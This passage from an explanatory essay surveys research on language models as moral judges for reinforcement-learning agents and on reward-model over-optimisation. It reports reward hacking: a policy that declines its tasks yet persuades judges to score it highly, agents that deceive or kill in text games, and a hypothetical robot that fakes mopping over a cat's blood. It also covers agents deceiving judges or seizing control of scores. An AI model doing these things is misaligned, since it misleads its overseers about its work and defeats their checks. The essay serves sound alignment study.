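where B(a) is 1 if RoBERTa's score for immorality is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 10 is enough to ban almost anything that RoBERTa objects to. For comparison, the team also tried putting the conscience in the reward, by subtracting 0.5 after every action that RoBERTa judged immoral. They then repeated both versions with the students' labels in place of RoBERTa, as a perfect judge. In the table, immorality is the total severity of the agent's harm to others in an average episode.

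| Agent | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, RoBERTa | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, RoBERTa | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Ban, perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The ban based on RoBERTa's verdicts reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of score. About half of that drop came from two of the 25 games. Hendrycks and colleagues also report a 64% reduction, which does not match their own table.

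The reward penalty reduced harm less than the ban did. Even with a perfect judge, which correctly penalized every immoral action, agents still did 40% as much harm as agents with no conscience. A penalty of 0.5 was probably too small to outweigh the points for some of those actions. An agent also learns from a penalty only after doing something harmful, while a ban can prevent the first harmful action. This makes it more plausible that Whittingham's robot would have kept killing some cats even with a perfect judge.

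Penalizing immoral actions in the reward was less successful than banning them, but it is more relevant to a brain-like AGI. A ban works only while the language model checks each action, and the agent still learns from points alone. A penalty can change what the agent comes to value. It can also reflect an action's consequences, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider its main advantage.

The small loss in score may not hold for better players. These agents completed less than 4% of the games on average. The expert walkthroughs completed them all, with an average immorality of 14.12, even though their writers avoided most unnecessary harm. An agent good enough to finish the games might have to give up many more points to behave well.

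In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a larger set of games. It has 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenes, and the player picks each action from a list. Labels record deception, theft, killing and other violations, as well as gains in power and losses to other characters' well-being. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), the agents that Pan's team trained only for reward were the best at reaching their goals and behaved worst.

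*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games. The agent trained for points earned 29.67% of the points available and committed 62% more violations than a player choosing actions at random. Another agent was trained with the conscience from the original study, a small language model that lowers the agent's estimates for harmful actions during training. It earned 27.65% of the points, about a fifteenth less, and committed 6% more violations than the random player. The random player is a low standard, however, since it picks harmful actions as readily as any others.

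Mujtaba and colleagues leave the trained agent unchanged and adjust its choices afterwards. They mix its action probabilities with those of a classifier that predicts one kind of harm. With equal weights, total violations fell to the random player's level, but the agent earned only 15.6% of the points, so the conscience used in training seems better overall. Their method is better suited to suppressing one particular harm. When the classifier for killing had full control, killing fell to about half the random player's rate. But agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the milder option in these games.

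The team also took agents that had trained with a conscience and steered them towards harm. Killing and deception rose almost to the level of agents trained for points alone. Anyone who controls the final choice of action can therefore undo much of the earlier training.

### Moral ratings as reward

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents according to GPT-3's verdicts, but the user had to describe the desired behaviour in the prompt. Some later experiments, such as Whittingham's, left more of the moral content to the language model.

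In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Zhaoyue Wang (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to answer as "a socially and morally aware person" and rate events from −10 to 10. Wang added these ratings to the rewards of an agent that had to collect a key and reach an exit. When a vase stood on the shortest path, an ordinary agent ran into it 215 times in 300 test episodes, while the agent with GPT-3.5's ratings never did. The agent with the ratings also approached badly rated objects less often while exploring. GPT-3.5's ratings were close to those of 15 people Wang surveyed, except for eating in public, which some pictured in a restaurant and others on a bus.

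In another room, the agent had to choose between a route where it killed a person, which GPT-3.5 rated −10, and a route where it broke ten vases, rated −3 each. The vases added up to −30, so an agent that maximizes total reward would kill the person. It would do the same with as few as four vases, which add up to −12.

Each rating looks reasonable on its own, but a scale that stops at −10 cannot show how much worse a death is than a broken vase. Many people in the Booth study made a related mistake. Wang corrected for the scale's limit by prompting GPT-3.5 to compare whole routes. GPT-3.5 picked the route that broke the vases, and each action on that route earned a small bonus. The agent eventually stopped killing the person.

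In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to assess an agent's possible actions under five moral theories: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. For each theory, the model produced a set of probabilities for the actions. They combined the five sets using a formula from sensor engineering that gave less weight to theories that conflicted with the rest. The agent's reward was the combined probability of the action it took.

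The agent had already learned its task from an ordinary reward. During the moral training, a penalty for straying too far from its old policy replaced that reward:

r = combined probability − λ × D(π, π₀)

Here D measures how far the new policy π differs from the old policy π₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. The agent therefore retained its skill at the task only because the penalty kept π close to π₀.

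In one test, the agent was a robot that had to cross a room of 8 by 8 squares to fetch milk, with five crying babies and six sleeping ones in the way. Moving onto a baby's square soothed it if it was crying and woke it if it was sleeping. The agent learned almost perfectly to soothe the crying babies and avoid waking the sleeping ones, though an agent with a hand-written reward of +1 for soothing a baby and −1 for waking one did better.

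GPT-4o-mini sometimes reasoned poorly about space. It would note a sleeping baby to the right, explain that waking it would be wrong, and still choose to go right because the milk was in that direction, even though going up would have brought the robot just as close to the milk. The larger GPT-4o handled such cases better. When the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to behave as a moral agent without naming any theory, it woke more babies and soothed fewer. An open question about human values was enough for Whittingham's cat, but such a question may not always elicit a model's best judgment.

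The second test was a driving game in which the agent had to avoid other cars and could rescue trapped grandmothers by driving through their positions. After the moral training, the agent made rescues but also had more collisions than before. A hand-written reward of 400 points per rescue had worse side effects, causing many lane changes and collisions, so the moral training balanced rescues and safe driving better. But how many collisions a rescue justifies is a moral question, and Dubey and colleagues did not ask people about it. Their "human" feedback came from programs that follow ethical rules, and they leave a comparison with real human judgments to later work.

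Some researchers still prefer to write moral rules by hand. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* does this for agents built on language models, so that people can read the values in the reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses formal norms and tries to penalise agents that escape a norm by making it stop applying. However, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) reports that a learner exploited a hand-written moral reward and suggests learning the reward from a moral judge's feedback.

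A language model can also be both the judge and the learner. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small Gemma model wrote arguments about moral dilemmas, compared them in pairs and learned from its own verdicts. The study concludes that training can make a model's judgments more consistent without making them better. A developer who checked only for consistency could miss that the judgments had not improved.

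### Easy cases and weak learners

Almost everyone agrees that a robot should not crush a cat, kill a person to save some vases or wake a baby for no reason. Success in these cases shows that a language model can recognise obvious, visible harms, which requires much less than a grasp of human values. A household robot would also face cases where decent people disagree. *RobotValues* (2026) tests vision-language models on household scenes where two values conflict, and finds that they struggle to prioritise the value they are told to when they favour the other by default. For example, if a family wanted privacy to come before tidiness, a model that favours tidiness by default might still reward the robot for moving a diary to tidy a bedside table.

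The worlds were also small enough for researchers to know the right answer. Whittingham could count the cats that died, and the students could label every harmful line of a game's code. Nobody could do this for an agent that runs a company, because the harm might come years later and go unrecorded. As Whittingham points out, a judge that misunderstands an event can't evaluate it morally.

None of these learners tried to deceive its judge. PPO makes a policy more likely to repeat actions that earned reward, and Whittingham's robot could move in only four directions. The robot had no concept of a judge and could not work out that GPT-4o-mini mistakes blood for a spill. A more capable robot that received its verdicts directly from GPT-4o-mini could discover that mistake, and might learn to kill the cat and then move back and forth over the stain as if mopping.

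## The claim that language models already contain a human value function

Whittingham never told GPT-4o-mini that the cat mattered, but it still flagged nearly every death as bad. In October 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett had already drawn a much broader conclusion from similar successes. He argued that GPT-4 comes close to being a function that judges outcomes about as people do, which many people had expected to be very hard to build.

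Barnett calls this a human value function, but in a learning agent it would serve as the reward function, not as the value function in the technical sense.

### The burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the old worry in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't understand language, so you identify her with a photograph and specify that the outcome is better the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

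If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition still allows other bad outcomes, because you also care about her health and her peace of mind, and you would trade some of these things against others, such as the life of the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He thinks a description of all the judgments a person would make could be finite, but not short.

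Barnett's argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers at MIRI thought that specifying a function that judges outcomes as people do was a hard and important part of AI alignment.
2. GPT-4 judges outcomes described in text about as well as an average person.
3. It does so legibly. A program can send it a description and read back a verdict, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent.
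4. Later models will do this better, and with images and other inputs as well as text.
5. Developers will therefore be able to query such a model about an outcome and use its answer as a good enough value function, where "good enough" means about as good as human judgment.

The user of a better Outcome Pump would not need to list every bad way out of the building, because a language model would rate the explosion as a disaster from a one-line description.

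Barnett's conclusion concerns only the value function. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that an agent trained on its answers would come to care about them. He treats that as a separate, unsolved problem. A commenter assumed that problem was solved and outlined a plan to train a separate agent on a language model's judgments. Barnett agreed that this was basically his proposal. He thought the general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction.

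### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to predict human approval easily, and that the hard part was making it want what people want. Yudkowsky compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work at all. In 2024 he added a note to the essay explaining that its point was how much has to go into an AI's preferences.

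Barnett says that this overlooks a third possibility between knowing and caring: stating human values on demand in a form that a program can use. To show that MIRI once considered this important, he cites a page on an alignment website. According to that page, a function that took a complete physical description of the universe and returned its true value would probably solve the whole problem. This supports him less than it seems to, because such a function would far exceed an average person's judgment. But premise 1 is only about what people used to think, and the conclusion can hold without it.

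One critic objected that asking GPT-4 what is good would no more solve alignment than having a program dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context. A language model can give thousands of verdicts quickly and cheaply, as Whittingham's did. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the model's judgments any wiser than the stranger's.

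Bensinger also pointed out that experience corrects wrong beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct wrong preferences. If the cleaning robot wrongly believes that its charger is in the kitchen, it will go there and find nothing. A commenter answered that developers can correct preferences through training, by penalising bad ones in as many examples as they like. Bensinger replied that an agent with an unrelated goal may expect to do better by acting as its programmers wish, and would then earn the same reward as one that shares their goal. Reward functions R₁ and R₂ in Eureka's search present the same difficulty.

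### A language model as the agent's goal

Earlier, in the days of GPT-3, a user of the same forum had asked about the "fragility of value", the thesis that a future shaped by almost the right values could still be worth nothing to us. The user made a more direct proposal, to use a language model as a powerful agent's utility function, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. The model would learn from a large collection of moral opinions, read a description of a possible world and predict whether a human would call it more beautiful than today's world.

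The first answer was that understanding a value is different from having it. The questioner replied that the two are the same if the model's output is the agent's goal. This is true of an agent that consults the language model about every plan and picks the highest-rated one, but not of an ordinary reinforcement learner, which picks plans with its own learned value function.

The person who gave the first answer accepted the reply but raised two more problems. First, a language model learns to predict text, so it might repeat the prevailing theory of what people value even if it had learned that they value something else. Second, an agent that maximises predicted approval has a reason to deceive the judge or seize control of the score.

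Others raised adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to make mistakes a person would not. The questioner hoped to catch these with a detector for unusual inputs, but a strong optimiser would also search for inputs that fool the detector. The questioner thought this was a problem only for the most powerful agents, and suggested that a weaker one might be safe and still useful for alignment research.

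One participant tested GPT-3 on moral questions. Its answers recommended giving money to a homeless man and did not endorse bullying a classmate to make friends. They also ruled out kicking kittens, even for someone who loved doing it. But when the question began by stating that kicking kittens was virtuous, and the more the better, the answer was that kicking four was better than kicking two. Such a crude trick would probably not work on a much better model, but the example shows how a false premise in the description can reverse an otherwise sound verdict.

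### What people say and what they would endorse

A commenter on Barnett's argument noticed that part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". Barnett means roughly what people say they value when asked. Yudkowsky often means what they would endorse if they knew more, reasoned better and had time to argue it out, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. In 2008 he wrote that the future will contain borderline cases nobody has imagined, and that people would need full moral arguments to settle them. GPT-4 can report the first kind of values. To work out the second kind, it would have to produce new moral ideas, which the commenter considered about as hard as making new scientific discoveries.

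Soares applied this to premise 2. He grants that GPT-4 knows to call an ambulance if you are meant to drive a woman in labour to hospital and your car has a flat tyre. He thinks the hard part is naming a goal that stays good when a very capable system pursues it as hard as it can. In his view, ordinary people can't do that directly, so a model that matches them can't either. Careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing an AI at the outcome of their own deliberation. He thinks pointing it at a language model's picture of human deliberation would probably go worse, because small errors in how the model reflects would grow into large differences in its conclusions.

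Barnett considers this standard too high. Yudkowsky himself has recommended starting with AI for limited tasks, and has said that by alignment he means an AI that doesn't kill everyone, not one with perfect values. An AI that looks for a cancer cure has to know that the patients should survive, which almost any adult could tell it.

Barnett seems to be right about limited tasks. His reply is weaker for an agent that acts for years and changes the circumstances in which people judge it. Suppose a household robot gradually takes over a family's decisions, starting with the shopping and ending with who they see. The family might approve of each step, and so might a judge that predicts their approval, but the family might well have refused if they had seen the result in advance.

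It is also hard to test a model's judgment on situations that no text describes. When the participant in the earlier exchange asked GPT-3 whether to upload one's mind into a simulation of permanent bliss, GPT-3 advised against uploading because it would mean giving up one's individuality. Philosophers have argued about a similar machine since the 1970s, so GPT-3 could have drawn on existing text. For a new kind of case, a model would have to extend old judgments, as a person would, and nobody could look up the right answer.

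### Verdicts that please the narrator

Several critics also objected that GPT-4's answers are only a proxy for human values. OpenAI trained it partly on people's ratings, so its answers are partly predictions of what raters will like. Raters usually like what is good, but some plans look better than they are. Barnett could reply that people make this mistake too, and that he only claimed GPT-4 judges as well as they do. But a model's judgments may also favor whoever is telling the story more than an impartial person's would.

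*Consistency Is Not Validity* had a small model judge moral conflicts from each party's perspective. In 45.3% of cases, the model sided with the narrator both times. Training it on its own verdicts barely changed this rate (44.0%), while the share of answers that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt instead of training the model lowered the rate of siding with both narrators to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

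If a judge evaluates an agent by reading a log the agent wrote, the agent is the narrator. A judge that tends to favor narrators would then reward the agent for describing its own work flatteringly.

### How steady the verdicts are

One verb in Whittingham's prompt could turn nearly all of a judge's verdicts negative. Newer models handle simple rewording better. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their reasoning modes on and off. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and each model gave both wordings the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs. Ten others came in three versions that varied details such as a person's race, religion or occupation. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict within three of these ten sets and GPT-5.5 within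 two. Both did so within one set when reasoning was on.

The models also mostly agreed with one another. Their overall agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. Madur picked out the other 21 because the models disagreed on them, so agreement there was necessarily low, at 0.08.

Counting the pairs of models that agree gives a better idea of how much the models disagreed. A 4–1 split leaves 6 of the 10 possible pairs in agreement, and a 3–2 split leaves 4. The average was 5.4, so in about 15 of the 21 scenarios only one model dissented. Reasoning raised the average to 6.7, though with so few scenarios this could be chance. Moral philosophers also dispute most of the 21 scenarios. Madur wrote the scenarios and did not collect human answers, so the study measures how far the models agree but can't show whether their answers are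 right.

Language models' verdicts are less stable on longer and messier stories. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Another model rewrote each post in several ways, and four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was to blame. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is about the rate expected from chance, because the models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when they judged the same post again.

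Retelling the story as a plain first-person or third-person account changed 24.3% of verdicts, though the conflict was the same. Adding one sentence could also push a verdict in a particular direction. The models blamed a narrator more if the narrator mentioned being blamed by other people, and often also if the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong.

The way the question was asked mattered even more. The study varied whether the model explained itself before giving a verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were instructions at all. Verdicts agreed 67.6% of the time between the formats with instructions, but only 35.7% stayed the same across all three formats. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because the study deliberately included equal numbers of posts with one clear culprit and posts where nobody or everybody was at fault. Some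 of the changes were also between neighbouring verdicts, such as "you are at fault" and "everyone is at fault".

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that models drew on different ethical frameworks in different languages and could reach different verdicts on equivalent situations. It found that these differences did not reliably reflect the values of each language's speakers.

A designer can prevent some of this by fixing the language and format of every report to the judge. This would make the judge more consistent but no more accurate, since the designer would still have to decide which format produces the best judgments. If the agent can influence how the report describes events, it may also learn which descriptions earn more reward. Barnett's premise 2 is most plausible in clear cases, where rewording rarely changes the model's answer. In disputed cases, the answer depends so much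 on how events are described that it is hard to say which answer should count as the human value function.

### Ordinary outcomes and the ones an optimiser finds

A judge that gives good verdicts on ordinary outcomes may still give bad ones on the outcomes that a strong optimiser would seek out. Barnett's evidence is mostly about ordinary outcomes. He also points to GPT-4's sensible behaviour, since it generally does what its users mean instead of what they literally say. But as one commenter observed, that behaviour comes largely from imitating people. It is weak evidence about what happens when a separate system, without those habits, tries to get the highest score that GPT-4 will give.

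A small calculation shows why the two questions can have different answers. Suppose a judge scores 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly and never gives a correct score above 0.9. The remaining plan is harmful, and the judge gives it a score of 1. If an agent considers 10 plans and takes the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks a harmful one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If it considers 10,000 plans, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%, even though the judge is just as accurate. The example assumes that the errors are independent and that each one produces a score higher than every correct score. Errors that make good plans look bad would do much less harm. Researchers have had to measure how quickly real judges fail under this kind of selection.

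Barnett accepts that a human-level specification of values could fail in strange ways under extreme optimisation. He hopes that many AIs with human-level ability and good values would help solve that problem before anyone builds a much stronger AI.

Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, grants that slightly wrong values lead to a nearly worthless world if a system pursues them hard enough over the long term. He argues that developers should not build such a system and should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power. That goal tolerates more error, because an AI with odd motives is safe as long as it rejects the dangerous options it actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though some adversarial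 images fool them.

Carlsmith is encouraged by how well today's models extend good behaviour to new situations, and notes that they learn concepts such as honesty early, from human text. A brain-like AGI that learned mostly from reward would not have that advantage. Its designers could still use a language model to penalise forbidden actions instead of rating whole futures, which would require less wisdom from the model. But the agent would learn to maximise a reward that includes these penalties, and it would receive no penalty for a forbidden action that the model failed to recognise.

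## What happens when a learner pushes hard on a learned judge

How quickly a judge fails under heavy selection depends on which errors it makes and how easily a learner finds them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurement that most later work builds on. They used language models that answer written prompts, because these can produce and score many answers. They use the term over-optimisation for when a learner pushes so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score still rises.

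### A judge trained to imitate a judge

Measuring true quality would have required people to rate an enormous number of answers, so Gao and colleagues treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those comparisons, much as Motif's reward model learned from Llama 2's. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then optimised a language model against one proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

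The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the PPO algorithm trains the model to write high-scoring answers.

In both cases, they measured how far the resulting policy π had moved from the starting policy π₀, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy gives, where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the two policies behave identically. For best-of-n sampling, it is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

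Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's faults outweigh the gains.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. With the illustrative constants α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, it goes as follows:

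| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. With 24 million, the selected answer would be no better than one picked at random, although the proxy's score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. The last row of the table is well beyond that range.

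For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. Without any restraint, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the curve held that far, a run about 2.7 times as long as the ideal would leave the model no better than when it started.

Individual answers don't always follow these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers. From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but the gold model scored much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated 0.55, slightly above the sponge. So the gold model has faults too, and the curves don't show them because they compare the proxy only with the gold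 model, not with people's judgments.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the proxy alone would not produce these curves. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average. Expected quality rises half as much as the score, so more optimisation never lowers it.

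Quality falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about unusual answers. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, the proxy may have learned to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors of this kind.

As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly, so true quality peaked higher and later. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons clearly improved results, but going through the same ones four times made no difference.

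Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what more data can achieve. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. However cleverly a system uses the comparisons, its average gain can't be much more than

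σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)})

With little optimisation, K sets the limit. With more, the amount of data sets it, and the limit grows very slowly as data is added. When p = 1, doubling the limit requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer who had 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The derivation assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for a network that generalises. But in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew about this slowly. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind will therefore give only modest help to a developer whose reward model is being exploited.

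### Staying close to the starting model

Developers of language models usually add a restraint called the KL penalty. The model receives

judge's score − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would give some bizarre answer once in a million attempts and the new policy gives it half the time. The ratio is 500,000 and its logarithm is 13.1, so with λ = 0.1 the answer loses 1.31 points. An answer that has merely become twice as likely loses 0.07. The judge would have to overrate the bizarre answer by a lot before it became worth giving. Because the starting model learned from human writing, the penalty keeps the new policy near things that people might plausibly have written.

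The evidence for the penalty is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Gao's experiments, it slowed the model's drift but did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model. It worked much like stopping training early, though the team warns that this may depend on their settings.

A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch would not have a decent reference policy π₀. Its earliest behaviour would be close to random movement, and a penalty for departing from that would only discourage it from becoming competent. Its designers could first teach it some safe behaviour and then use the resulting policy as the reference. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that keeping the situations a policy visits close to those a base policy visits can prevent reward hacking and still allow real improvement. But this requires a reasonable base policy, and the designers would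 still have to find a reward that produces one.

Even with a safe reference, the right penalty strength may not exist. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this with small gridworld agents that had first learned safe behaviour without any language model. It checked whether any penalty strength λ would make a truly better policy score above both the safe policy and one that exploited the reward. In two of the four worlds, no λ did so in any of the ten runs, for either of two kinds of agent, because any penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement.

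An agent that learns for years would also outgrow a fixed reference, so its designers could periodically replace the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that such resets gave a language model higher true reward than one long stage of training. However, in theory k stages with penalty λ have the same best policy as a single stage with penalty λ/k. Each reset therefore weakens the overall penalty, and after enough resets the agent's policy could end up almost any distance from the original reference.

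### Language models as judges

Gao's proxies output only a score, but today's judges can reason about an answer before scoring it, which might make them harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like Gao's. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores.

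When the judges gave scores without reasoning, every policy eventually exploited them. The policies got near-perfect scores from their own judges while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, this happened later and the gold scores peaked higher. Neither a KL penalty nor scoring guidelines written by the gold judge prevented it.

Judges that had learned to reason from the gold judge's own reasoning only appeared to solve the problem. The gold judge's marks kept rising too, but when the team read the answers, they found that their most successful policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, was no longer doing the tasks. It wrote text that declined the request and persuaded judges that this deserved high marks. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which chose the policy's output over that of an older Google model about 90% of the time on a public test of creative writing.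 Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to counter the trick did not help.

In this case, a graph of the proxy and gold scores would have shown two rising curves and no over-optimisation. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed a problem either. On a fixed set of answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but training with it produced a very different result.

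*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the new credit a judge gave was undeserved. The judges checked answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria, and a panel of three leading models checked the judges. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, as in Whittingham's experiment, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. For science criteria, the share rose from 63% to 75%. When the stronger gpt-oss-120b was the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

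On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own scores were highest at or near the end of training, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to stop.

A stronger judge could not make up for an incomplete list of criteria. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the list's weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, since it is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. A list of good actions for a household robot would probably have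 the same weakness.

Learners don't exploit every flaw in a judge. In an experiment cited in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), researchers planted eight biases in judges. Learners exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) explains much of this variation by the number of undeserved rewards a learner receives per step. If a learner gives 256 answers per step, 2% of them follow some worthless pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 60% of the time, the learner receives about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 undeserved rewards per step.

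Exploitation occurred in 12 of the team's 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest product was always the first to take hold. Predicting from the judge's error rate alone would have identified the right pattern in only six of those 12 runs. All 12 used hard problems, where honest answers rarely received any reward. The team had first trained the learner to produce the worthless patterns, because it almost never produced them on its own. Runs without this training showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A judge can therefore have a serious fault that does no harm until a learner happens to find it.

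### What the remedies achieved

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth. If J judges are equally noisy and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is as good as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98. Nor does agreement among the judges show that they are right, because an error they all share produces no disagreement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from the average verdict of four different language models. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but after long training it still rose while the model's accuracy in mathematics fell.

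A developer can also use the panel more cautiously. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two ways: taking the lowest score, or subtracting an amount that grows with the judges' disagreement. Both make it harder for the learner to raise its reward by fooling one judge, but they don't help when the same trick fools every judge.

Retraining the reward model as the learner changes is more promising. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, should add βd log k to the true score. The score at the peak of a single run is βd, so four rounds would multiply it by about 2.4 at the same distance. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds.

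In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small language models. In the first round, the true score dropped below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds, it stayed positive even past that point if each round restarted from the original policy. Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked best. The gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation always remained.

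When the team continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting it, a policy that had over-optimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. In one such setup, the average true score didn't get above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had apparently lost too much of its variety to recover. This is a problem for an agent meant to learn continuously, because restarting it would erase most of what it had learned.

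Two other remedies are more specialised. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a learner's answers shrank to short, empty phrases that its judge accepted. Judges retrained on examples of this trick resisted it well, but a developer has to know about a trick to collect examples of it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to answers chosen for their high scores, so that a learner can optimise it without a KL penalty. However, the method takes its sample answers from an initial policy, so it too needs a reasonable starting policy, which is a problem for an agent that doesn't have one.

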